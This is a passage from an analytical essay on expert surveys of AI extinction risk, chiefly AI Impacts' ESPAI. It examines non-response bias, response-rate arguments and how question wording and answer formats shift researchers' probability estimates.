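| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

In the ESPAI, "started" means answering at least one question, while UCL may have counted people who did less. Grace compares her share of starters with UCL's share of analysed replies, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Counting only people who finished, her rate was still more than two and a half times UCL's, so the criticism is weaker but still holds.

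The 2026 paper answers some of her other points. It describes how the team built its list and says that the team analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. That presumably explains the missing fifth, though it is a surprisingly large share to lose this way. The team only acknowledges that some self-selection is likely, whereas AI Impacts paid participants and compared respondents with non-respondents. The ESPAI's method is better for estimating what the whole field thinks, while UCL's open question is better for learning what researchers think of unprompted.

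### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI eventually causes extinction or something comparable. She might also see fake videos every week and expect them to affect the next election. She could tell UCL that misinformation worries her most and give AI Impacts the 5 per cent figure without contradicting herself, because UCL asked which worry comes first and AI Impacts asked how likely one particular outcome is. She can take the risk of extinction seriously even if misinformation worries her more.

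UCL's 3.4 per cent cannot refute the ESPAI medians, because it would be the same whether the other 96.6 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction at zero or at 10 per cent. When Responsible AI UK presents the result as evidence that researchers are not "concerned" about extinction, it makes much the same mistake as Oren Etzioni, who inferred a lack of concern from answers about dates. The surveys agree where they overlap, since the ESPAI respondents also ranked false information well above machines with the wrong goals.

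O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That fits poorly with their own finding that about half consider artificial general intelligence inevitable. They also advise policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This is a judgement about which risks deserve attention, and neither a count of researchers' worries nor a median of 5 per cent can settle it.

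A critic can still object that if the imaginary researcher really believes there is a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying, it is strange that fake videos worry her more. She might answer that the catastrophe seems far off, or that she can do something about the videos. People's worries also often don't grow in proportion to the stakes. Her "5 per cent" may also have been a polite way of writing "unlikely, but who knows" rather than a considered belief. The UCL survey provides no way to distinguish between these explanations, because none of its respondents gave a probability.

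## Whether those who did not answer think differently

In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers by email, and 15,681 of them did not answer. If these people are less worried about AI than the 2,778 who replied, the published figures are too high. Nobody has a record of their opinions, so the argument is about how much they would have to differ from the respondents to change the results, and whether a difference that large is likely.

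### The "4 per cent" response rate

Some researchers never take the survey, which statisticians call *unit non-response*. Others take it but skip a question or give up before reaching it, which is *item non-response*. Both can bias a result, since people may not answer because of their views. But many answers are missing from the ESPAI because the software showed most questions to only a random 5 to 50 per cent of respondents, which does not cause this bias.

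*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, by Sundin, overlooked this. It disputed a popular claim, based on the 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The claim came from the loss-of-control question, which 162 people answered. AI Impacts had invited 4,271, so Sundin calculated a 4 per cent response rate for the question and called it unreasonable to draw far-reaching conclusions from the answers.

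| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered the long-run question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Finished the survey | 536 | 2,650 |
| Answered the loss-of-control question | 162 | 661 |
| Loss-of-control answers as a share of those invited | 3.8% | 3.6% |

Sundin's division is correct, but the result is not a response rate, because most of the 738 respondents never saw the question. The same calculation for 2023 gives 3.6 per cent, although four times as many people answered. The general version in 2023 gives 7.2 per cent, only because the software showed it to half the respondents instead of a quarter. Sundin also divides 162 by 738 and calls the result, 22 per cent, low, but that figure too mostly reflects how many people the software picked to see the question.

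A fairer response rate would count only the invitees who would have been assigned the loss-of-control question if the software had made its random draw before AI Impacts sent the invitations. The question came near the end of the survey, so the share of these invitees who answered it should be about the share of all invitees who reached the end, which is 536 ÷ 4,271, or 12.5 per cent. That is three times Sundin's figure but clearly below the 17 per cent that AI Impacts reports for the whole survey.

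The gap between 17 and 12.5 per cent comes from people who gave up partway. Grace denies in her FAQ that many people dropped out, and she is right about 2023, when 95 per cent finished. In 2022, according to Grace and colleagues, only 73 per cent did. If everyone who gave up in 2022 would have put the risk of losing control below 10 per cent, the "half of AI researchers" would shrink to about 36 per cent of those who started the survey. This is a worst case, and people abandon long questionnaires for many reasons, but it is a better objection to the 2022 figure than the one about 4 per cent.

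Showing a question to fewer people widens the margin of error. Of the 162 people who answered, 81, or half, gave 10 per cent or more. The margin is about 8 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 58 per cent. If all 536 people who finished the survey had answered the question, the margin would have been about 4 points.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

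Unit non-response is a much larger problem. Suppose that 15 per cent of the people invited reply and 40 per cent of those are concerned, meaning that they put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Concerned respondents make up 6 per cent of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.40). If no non-respondents are concerned, the true share for the whole field is 6 per cent. If all of them are, it is 91 per cent (6 + 85). The survey can't narrow this range without an assumption about the non-respondents.

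Neither end of this range is believable. The true share could be 6 per cent only if every concerned researcher answered the email and fewer than one in ten of the others did. It could be 91 per cent only if every unconcerned researcher answered and about one in fifteen of the concerned did. Real differences in willingness to answer are smaller, and a simple formula shows how they would affect the estimate.

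Let *s* be the concerned share among respondents, and suppose that concerned people were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. The true share is then

*s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

Suppose 100 researchers answered a survey and 40 of them are concerned about extinction risk. If 20 per cent of concerned researchers answered but only 10 per cent of the others did, the 40 came from a pool of 200 and the remaining 60 from a pool of 600. Then 200 of the 800 researchers, or 25 per cent, are concerned, compared with 40 per cent of the respondents.

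The table shows the formula's results for this example and for the 58 per cent of respondents in 2023 who put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5 per cent or more.

| How many times as likely the concerned were to answer (*k*) | True share if 40% of respondents are concerned | True share if 58% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 73% |
| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
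| 3 | 18% | 32% |

The right-hand column matters for the headline median because a median of 5 per cent requires at least half the field to answer 5 per cent or more. The true share drops below half once *k* passes about 1.4, which is a small difference in response rates. If 17.4 per cent of the more worried researchers and 12.6 per cent of the less worried had answered, the overall rate would still have been 15 per cent, and a slightly larger gap would have put the field's true median below 5 per cent.

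It would take a larger difference in response rates to bring the median down to zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave a non-zero probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. At least that many therefore saw some risk of the bad outcome, and for the median among all researchers to be zero, those who see some risk would have to have been at least 1.8 times as likely to answer as those who see none. The worried minority is harder still to explain away, because even if *k* were 3, nearly one researcher in five in the example would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

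Worried researchers may also have been less likely to answer, which would make *k* smaller than 1. The 2026 review of forecasting methods notes that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. Alternatively, an email about the future of AI may appeal to people who expect AI to matter a great deal, for good or ill. The sample would then overstate the chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, much as participants in the Oxford AGI conferences gave high probabilities to both.

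### What response-rate standards can show

After the 2023 results appeared, readers argued online about whether a survey with a 15 per cent response rate should change anyone's mind. One, who had run surveys, said that medical journals would generally reject it, and that *JAMA* asks for a response rate above 60 per cent and the *BMJ* for more than 65. The critic thought bias especially likely here because many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks and might not have opened the survey.

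The journals have a good reason for their rule, because a high response rate limits how large *k* can be. The response rate does not appear in the formula, so a survey with a 15 per cent response rate is exactly right if *k* is 1. But if 60 per cent of the invited researchers had answered and 40 per cent of those were concerned, the true share would lie between 24 and 64 per cent, whatever the others thought. That range is wide, but it excludes the more extreme possibilities without guesswork about motives.

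Grace and colleagues answer that their response rate is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent and larger mailings got lower rates, so a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10 per cent. They add that surveys of scientists often get low rates. Other surveys on AI risk have had low rates too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them, or 20 per cent, completed the survey. Grace's FAQ also cites the UCL survey, which had a rate of 4 per cent. These comparisons defend the organisers against a charge of carelessness, but they don't make the results more accurate, because many surveys could share the same bias.

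The critic's belief that many AI researchers are unconcerned was based on conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues. Grace asked why this should be a less biased source than the survey. Her question was fair, because a professor's friends are also a sample, and one that nobody drew at random or checked for refusals. The language researchers in the 2022 survey by Michael's team had also badly misjudged their colleagues' views.

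Another reader asked the critic to estimate the bias. This reader thought it implausible that concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, or even twice, because the invitation said the survey was about progress in AI. The largest known differences in response rate between groups of researchers were about 1.5 to one, so a published 40 per cent might really be 30 or 50. The formula gives 31 per cent if the concerned were 1.5 times as likely to answer (*k* = 1.5), and 50 per cent if the unconcerned were.

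This defends the survey's broad message well. But the same allowance of 1.5 reduces the 58 per cent to 48, which puts the median below 5 per cent. Someone who accepts the allowance can still say that a large minority of the field is worried, but not that the typical researcher gives an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance.

### What recipients knew before they decided

Opinions about extinction can affect who answers only if people have some idea that the survey will ask about it. The 2023 invitation did not mention risks, but it contained links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed that the survey would cover extinction. The survey was also fairly well known by then. Grace says that the 2016 paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

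Katja Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that few people recognised the organisation. In 2016, when AI Impacts was obscure, the response rate was higher than in 2023 and the median for an extremely bad outcome was the same. In 2024, four respondents mentioned "Katja" in their written comments, and two of them said they knew of her. She also expects people who studied in the United States to recognise the organisers more often than people who studied in Europe or Asia, yet the median for an extremely bad outcome was at least 5 per cent in every region.

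The 2022 trial of sender names is weaker evidence than it sounds. Emails under the various names got replies from 8 or 9 per cent of recipients before reminders. Some combinations did a little better or worse, but with no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford with FHI did especially badly. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches, changed other parts of the email at the same time and favoured whatever seemed to be working.

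Even a careful comparison of response rates under different institute names could have missed a bias in who responded. An institute known for warnings about AI might attract worried researchers and put off sceptical ones in equal numbers, which would leave the response rate unchanged but badly skew the answers. Detecting this would require comparing the answers given under each name as well as the response rates.

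### People who saw the questions and left

Some people saw the questions before deciding whether to answer. According to Grace and colleagues, 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. They could read up to three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. At least one person, Thomas Dietterich, read the questions and declined because of their perspective.

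AI Impacts regards the possible bias from this group as small, and it is probably right. Including the 492 would have brought the median on the long-run question below 5 per cent only if about 94 per cent of them had answered below 5 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of those who stayed. A difference that large is hard to believe if many of them left on the first or second page, before the subject came up.

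Hardly anyone who started the survey quit before the end. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5 per cent of respondents quit early and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest skipped the direct extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 per cent. People quitting or skipping the question therefore can't account for the 2023 result.

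Grace also argues from the low drop-out rate that few researchers refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, many others should have quit when they came upon such questions unprepared. This is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey, and will get $50 for finishing it, will put up with a question that might have led them to delete the invitation. Those who most dislike the subject may also never have started the survey.

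Only 3 per cent of those who did not answer opened the survey and left. The other 15,189 never opened it. They may have been busy, or the email may have gone to a spam folder. Analysing behaviour inside the survey provides no evidence about them.

In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who did not want to take part to give their reason through a link, and twelve did. Two of them were partly motivated by the consequences they expected from such research. One did not want to help the campaign to slow down AI, and the other thought long-term risks were drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace takes this to suggest that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. She thinks this unlikely, and says the effect would be small even so.

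Suppose that 10 per cent of non-respondents to the 2023 survey stayed away because they reject the whole idea and would have answered below 5 per cent, while the rest resemble the respondents. The share of the field giving at least 5 per cent would fall from 58 to 53 per cent, and the median would not change. If the rate were instead two in twelve, or 17 per cent, the share would fall to just under half. Twelve people are far too few to show which rate is closer, and people who explain why they won't take a survey are unlikely to be typical of those who ignore it. Grace notes that even "no time" can reflect an opinion, if the person would have found time for a subject that worried them.

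### The 2023 comparison with non-respondents

AI Impacts could not ask the non-respondents what they thought, so Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information, with some guesswork, to record each person's gender, region, the year they began a PhD, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They then checked whether respondents' answers varied with such traits.

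| Group | How well it was represented | How its answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on the direct extinction questions, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% overall |
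| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median of 10% on the direct questions for those who graduated in Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

According to the article's abstract, most groups responded at similar rates, but the first three rows show larger gaps than that suggests. These gaps have little effect on the results. A low response rate matters little when a group answers like everyone else. Women did answer differently, but they make up only about one in ten of the researchers, so correcting their share would move any percentage in the results by at most about 3 points, even if every woman disagreed with every man. If more researchers from Asia had replied, the figures for extinction would probably have been higher.

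So the traits that AI Impacts could look up do not explain the result. But the critics worry that researchers' views on extinction risk affected whether they replied, and nobody can look up those views. A researcher who dismisses the risk and one who fears it may have the same employer, degree and number of citations. Reweighting the answers to match the field's mix of employers and regions would not solve this, because it assumes, for example, that academics who replied think like academics who did not.

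In the same comparison, the ratio of respondents to non-respondents was about 1.6 times as high among academics as among industry researchers. If concern about AI risk had made as much difference to who answered, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 per cent. Employer is likely to have mattered more, though, because $50 for a quarter of an hour is a stronger incentive for a doctoral student than for an engineer at a large technology company. The invitation email didn't mention extinction, so opinions about it had much less chance to affect who replied.

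### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

The best evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the survey comes from respondents' answers when asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of "very little" and "It has come up in conversation a few times" as an example of "a little". "A great deal" meant that the subject had been a particular interest.

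Only 10.3 per cent chose "a great deal". Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would give that answer, so Grace treats the figure as a rough upper limit on their share of the sample. Even if all of these respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, removing them would leave a sample in which about 53 per cent did so and the median was still 5 per cent. The headline number therefore cannot be due only to a rush of committed activists.

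Grace also looks separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to have taken a survey because of it. Their median answer on the direct extinction questions was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9 per cent.

The journal article gives conflicting figures for that second group, the people who had thought more about the subject. In one table, 71 per cent of them put the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome above 10 per cent. In another, their median answer to the same question is 5 per cent. Both cannot be right, because if 71 per cent of a group answer above 10 per cent, the group's median must also be above 10 per cent. The figures for people who had thought little about the subject are compatible,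 with 34 per cent answering above 10 per cent and a median of 5 per cent, and Grace's argument depends only on these.

AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people are not responsible for the median being at least 5 per cent. This is convincing for the respondents, but it does not show that the non-respondents agree with them. A researcher may have given the matter almost no thought because she considers it silly, and she may see an email about the future of AI progress the same way. If people like her ignored the invitation while equally uninformed but more open-minded colleagues accepted it, the respondents who had thought little about the matter would have the same bias as the whole sample, for a reason unrelated to activism.

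Respondents who had barely considered the subject are the strongest evidence against selection bias in the survey, but for the same reason their estimates are the weakest evidence about the danger itself. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat 5 per cent as an expert estimate, though it matters little to someone who wants to know how researchers react when asked.

### How to find out

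Only answers from the people who did not respond would settle the question. Grace acknowledges in her FAQ that AI Impacts could do more here, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating what difference it makes. The critic in the online discussion similarly suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead of 20,000 and offering each $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. The critic found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant.

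AI Impacts could follow up by picking 400 of the 15,681 non-respondents at random and offering each of them $500 to answer only the long-run question, which would take a couple of minutes. If 240 replied, the payments would total $120,000, somewhat less than the total for paying $50 to each of the 2,778 respondents in 2023. The share of the field whose views are unknown would fall from 85 per cent to about 34 per cent.

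The outcome would be easy to read. Respondents make up 15 per cent of the field and 58 per cent of them gave at least 5 per cent, so the field's median stays at 5 or above only if at least 49 per cent of the non-respondents did the same:

(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 49%.

With 240 replies, the margin of error would be about 6 points. A result of 60 per cent would rebut the charge against the survey, and a result of 30 per cent would show that the published median is too high. A result between roughly 43 and 55 per cent would leave the median in doubt, but would still show that close to half of the people who ignored the survey share the concern.

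Money might not be enough to get 240 replies. When Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 of their non-respondents, 25 still did not reply. Etzioni got a 41 per cent response rate with a single question sent out by the fellows' association, so a short questionnaire from a trusted sender may raise the response rate more than a larger fee. A cheaper check would be to compare the researchers who answered the first email with those who answered only after several reminders. If the late respondents were much less worried, the people who never answered would probably be less worried still.

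## How far the wording of the questions makes the numbers

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly split its respondents into two halves and asked each, in a different form, when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. One half's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the other half's within 34 years. Random halves should hold much the same views, so the form of the question must account for nearly all of the difference. AI Impacts also asked about catastrophe in several forms. Those results varied less than the dates did, but the surveys have never included the change of format that made by far the largest difference in a survey of the public.

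### Dates that moved with the question

The half that arrived at 17 years got the *fixed-probabilities* version, which asked for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The other half got the *fixed-years* version, which asked for the chance of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Suppose a respondent in this second half answered 10, 30 and 60 per cent. A curve drawn through those three points reaches 50 per cent after about 40 years, though the respondent never named that year. Grace and colleagues fitted such a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

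The fixed-years version produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities version in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues don't say why. Perhaps people readily give a low probability to a machine nobody has seen arriving within ten years, but think of nearby years first when they have to name a year for a 10 per cent chance. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two versions. The forecast would have been 2040 using only the fixed-probabilities answers and 2057 using only the fixed-years answers.

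Wording affects the trend in the forecasts less than it affects the forecasts themselves. Even the half of respondents with the later forecast gave 34 years, which was shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast. AI Impacts used both versions of the question each time, so the move towards earlier dates was not a product of wording.

Asking about "occupations" (full automation of labour) instead of "tasks" (HLMI) had a much larger effect. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Respondents in 2016 put it 75 years after HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 years in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, still 56 years by the end of 2024.

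Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences. Only the people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the question about all jobs first estimated when four specific jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then did the same for an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs.

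A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI answers than to those for full automation. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area kept up the same pace, the median one would reach that level in 19 years. When asked directly, respondents gave medians of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

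The definitions are also easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers checked, describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. A hurried respondent could make the same mistake and would then give a much later date.

In 2023, half the people who answered the question about AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI, and it did not affect the results. But the format of a question alone could double researchers' answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a subject they know something about, so it would be surprising if their numbers for human extinction were any more stable.

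### Four questions about one disaster

The table compares the long-run impact question of 2023 with the three direct extinction questions.

| Question | Outcome | Cause | Assumes HLMI | Time limit | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes that must add up to 100% | HLMI | Yes | None | 9% | 38% |
| General | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | No | None | 16.2% | 47% |
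| Loss of control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | No | None | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | No | 100 years | 14.4% | 41% |

The median was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for the other three. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the direct questions mostly consistent and close to those on the long-run question. That is a fair description of the medians but not of the means, the highest of which is more than twice the lowest.

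(At one point the journal article describes the shares for the direct questions as people who gave *more* than 10 per cent. That can't be right for loss of control, because if 51 per cent had gone above 10, the median would be above 10 too. "At least", the wording in the abstract, fits.)

The long-run question oddly has the lowest mean, although there is reason to expect the highest. Its outcome, "extremely bad", is broader than the others, and only this question included an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist.

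There is a coherent way to get these answers. A respondent might think that weaker AI could destroy humanity before HLMI ever exists, for instance by helping someone design a virus. Call the chance of that *q*. Even if HLMI is certain to follow otherwise, the answer to the general question can be no higher than

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 9%.

This reaches 16.2 per cent only if *q* is about 8 per cent. The average respondent would then have to fear the weaker machines almost as much as the stronger ones. Some may well do so, but the answer format probably explains more of the gap. When five boxes must add up to 100, a large number in one leaves little for the rest, and a person with no idea might put 20 in each. Given a single box, the same person might write 50, meaning that it will either happen or it won't. That answer is 30 points higher, so such people would have to make up about a quarter of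 all respondents to account for the whole gap of 7 points. That seems too many, though they could account for part of it.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. About half the respondents had read the summary of Stuart Russell's argument before they reached the direct question. AI Impacts chose this group at random and has published its data, so anyone could check whether the group gave higher answers than the other respondents.

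The time limit slightly lowered both the mean and the share who gave at least 10 per cent, as logic requires. Taken at face value, the means imply that respondents place almost 90 per cent of the risk within the next hundred years. But many respondents may have given the same number they would have given without a time limit.

Much the same opinions can look more optimistic when a survey doesn't ask for probabilities. In a 2023 Generation Lab survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17 per cent were pessimistic. Many of these optimists may also have seen a small but real chance of disaster, as nearly half of the ESPAI's optimists did that year, but they had no way to say so in the survey.

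### A part larger than the whole

The loss-of-control question is narrower than the general one, which also covers people deliberately using AI to make a weapon or fight a war. Yet the loss-of-control question had the higher median answer in both 2022 and 2023, at 10 per cent compared with 5 per cent.

The medians make the oddity look larger than it is. In 2023, 51 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of the other gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, and with groups of this size, chance could produce a difference of nearly 5 points. As with the change from 2023 to 2024, a small difference doubled the median because people answered in round numbers. The gap between the means, 3.2 points, is harder to attribute to chance. Even if every answer had been either 0 or 100, which would make the means as unreliable as possible, chance would rarely have produced a gap above 3.6 points, and the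 real answers were much less spread out. Since the 2022 medians showed the same pattern, the effect is probably real, but it amounts to only a few points.

Naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Some respondents may also have misread the question, which is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction". They could easily have taken the inability as given and estimated only how likely extinction would be once control was lost. That probability could reasonably be much higher than the probability of both happening.

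This is a problem for how Grace combines the versions in her FAQ for AI Impacts, where she treats the median for a narrower version as a minimum for the general risk. By that reasoning, the general risk would be at least 10 per cent, based on the loss-of-control answers, but the people who got the general question gave a median of 5 per cent. The inference requires consistent answers across versions, and these were not consistent. The direct answers to the general question are safer evidence for the 5 per cent figure.

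### One chance in how many?

A survey of the public found a much larger effect. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and experts estimated the risks of various catastrophes. Alongside the tournament, the organisers put some of the same questions to college graduates, most of them from the United Kingdom and the United States, as Bridget Williams describes in a post written with the institute.

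In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues reported that when the graduates gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent, or 1 in 20. When the organisers instead showed examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first figure is about 750,000 times the second. Both are for extinction from any cause, but Grace and colleagues report a gap of about the same size for existential risk from AI.

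One of the examples was the chance of being killed by lightning, which the organisers gave as 1 in 300,000. An answer of 1 in 15 million therefore makes human extinction this century, from any cause, fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning. It is hard to believe either that the graduates had held this view all along or that they had weighed the matter and settled on 1 in 20. Most of them probably had no number in mind until the form suggested a range, which was 1% to 99% when it had a box for a percentage and one in thousands or millions when it listed freak accidents.

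The organisers had changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples beside it. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the tournament, proposed a way to separate their effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing very small ones, such as the 0.00001 per cent chance that a random newborn becomes US president. A second group would answer as "1 in X" after seeing everyday odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a particular number on a die, or 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident in one's lifetime. If the second group still gave about 1 in 20, the rare examples would be responsible for the tiny numbers, and the format would not matter much.

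An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had not spent much time on this one, and that they were surprised by its size.

### Whether "5 per cent" means 5 per cent

A researcher answering the ESPAI who thinks extinction is practically impossible might write "5%" because it looks like a small number. Grace takes this concern seriously in her FAQ but gives several reasons to doubt it.

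Grace argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 per cent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would get to 5. This is convincing as a description of careful people, but the graduates did get to 5. Unless those who answered as "1 in X" were very different people, many of the graduates would have accepted a far smaller number in that format. Grace assumes that respondents are rounding off a real estimate, but the experiment suggests that many people don't have one.

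Her better argument is about the higher answers, which many respondents gave. If "5 per cent" really means less than 1, she asks, does "10 per cent" mean less than 2, and what does "50 per cent" mean? It would be strange if all the higher figures were confused attempts to give a tiny one, and also strange if many researchers really put the risk above 10 per cent but hardly any put it around 5.

What respondents meant by "5 per cent" affects the median, the survey's most quoted number, much more than it affects the finding that a large minority of researchers are worried. On the long-run question in 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least 5 per cent and 38 per cent gave at least 10. Most of the 20 per cent in between presumably wrote exactly 5. If just over two in five of this group meant "practically never", fewer than half of all respondents would really see a 5 per cent chance, and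 the median would drop below 5. The mean would fall by only about half a point, and the share giving at least 10 per cent would not change.

Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it proves common, the tiny numbers need not be more reliable than the usual ones. She is right about both, and the comparison with lightning supports her. But if nobody can say which format comes closer to people's real opinion, both the percentages and the tiny numbers are weaker evidence of that opinion.

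She also points to people who have thought about the subject before. They will have come across other improbable dangers, so if such examples reliably lowered people's estimates, this group should give lower answers than everyone else. In the 2023 survey they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This is evidence, but people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it, and the survey compares different people, so it can't show how anyone's estimate changed. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities than almost anyone, and their estimates in the 2022 tournament were much lower than those of the AI experts who took part, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

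Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible to the effects of wording. It probably does to some extent, since machine learning researchers work with probabilities every day and know that 5 per cent is 1 in 20. Even so, their estimated wait for HLMI doubled when they were asked the fixed-years version of the question. A factor of two is far smaller than a factor of 750,000, and nobody has tested where between them the effect on researchers' answers about extinction would fall.

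### Extinction or disempowerment

The direct questions cover both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so even a respondent who means exactly 5 per cent has not given her probability that everyone dies. People in a disempowered future might live in comfort while machines make every decision that matters. "Permanent" rules out a collapse from which humanity recovers. "Similarly" and "severe" limit the answer to outcomes about as bad as extinction, but respondents must decide for themselves which outcomes those are.

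The phrase "of the human species" is also ambiguous. If a small group used AI to rule the world forever, most people would have lost all say over their future, but humans would still be in charge. Respondents might differ on whether to count this.

Each answer combines the probability of extinction with the probability of disempowerment without extinction. A respondent who writes 5 per cent may put extinction at 4 per cent or at 0.1 per cent, so the answer sets only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Likewise, the 2023 median of 5 per cent for the general question shows that the median for literal extinction was at most 5 per cent, and it could have been close to zero. Portfolio rightly warns against reading the 2024 figures as the chance that humanity dies out.

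AI Impacts' publications contain two hints about what respondents had in mind. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues note that answers to the long-run question were close to those on the direct ones, which might suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or comparable disempowerment. This inference is weak because the medians were close but the means were 9 and 16 per cent, and the questions differ in several ways that could have cancelled out. Separately, written comments led Grace to suspect that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers. Both readings could be true if most of those who fear the worst are thinking of a world in which people survive without power. But comments from a few respondents are little evidence of how the thousands of others divided their 5 or 10 per cent between extinction and disempowerment.

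AI Impacts could separate the two outcomes by asking for one probability of extinction and another of permanent disempowerment without extinction. Asking about disempowerment separately might itself raise the total, because it would draw attention to an outcome that is easy to skim over in a long sentence. It would therefore be wise to give a random half of the respondents the old wording, both to measure this effect and to preserve the comparison with earlier years.

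### The missing experiment

AI Impacts could use the same survey to test the "1 in X" effect on AI researchers. It would randomly divide the people who now get a direct question into five groups and give all of them the general version. One group would see the current wording. The other four would separate the two changes that the Forecasting Research Institute made together. They would answer either as a percentage or as "1 in X", and see either everyday or very rare events as examples, with one group for each combination.

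If as many people responded as in 2023, each group would have more than 500 people. That is enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in the share who give at least a one-in-ten chance, and an effect as large as the one in the public survey would be obvious with a few dozen. If the share stayed near its present level in all five groups, the objection based on the graduates' answers would fail. If the share fell sharply wherever people saw rare events, the published percentages would mostly reflect the lack of such examples. If it fell sharply in both "1 in X" groups, regardless of the examples, the percentage box would be the cause of the higher answers.

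A collapse would not show which numbers were better. To help find out, AI Impacts could have each group also estimate the chances of uncommon events with known frequencies, such as car accidents, and see which format produced more accurate answers. That format may still fail for extinction, where nobody can check the answer. But the survey can at least establish what people mean by showing them each answer in the other form and letting them change it. Someone who wrote "5%", for example, would be told that this is one chance in twenty. Researchers who had written 5% to avoid saying "never" would presumably correct it.

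## Whether AI researchers can judge the chance of extinction

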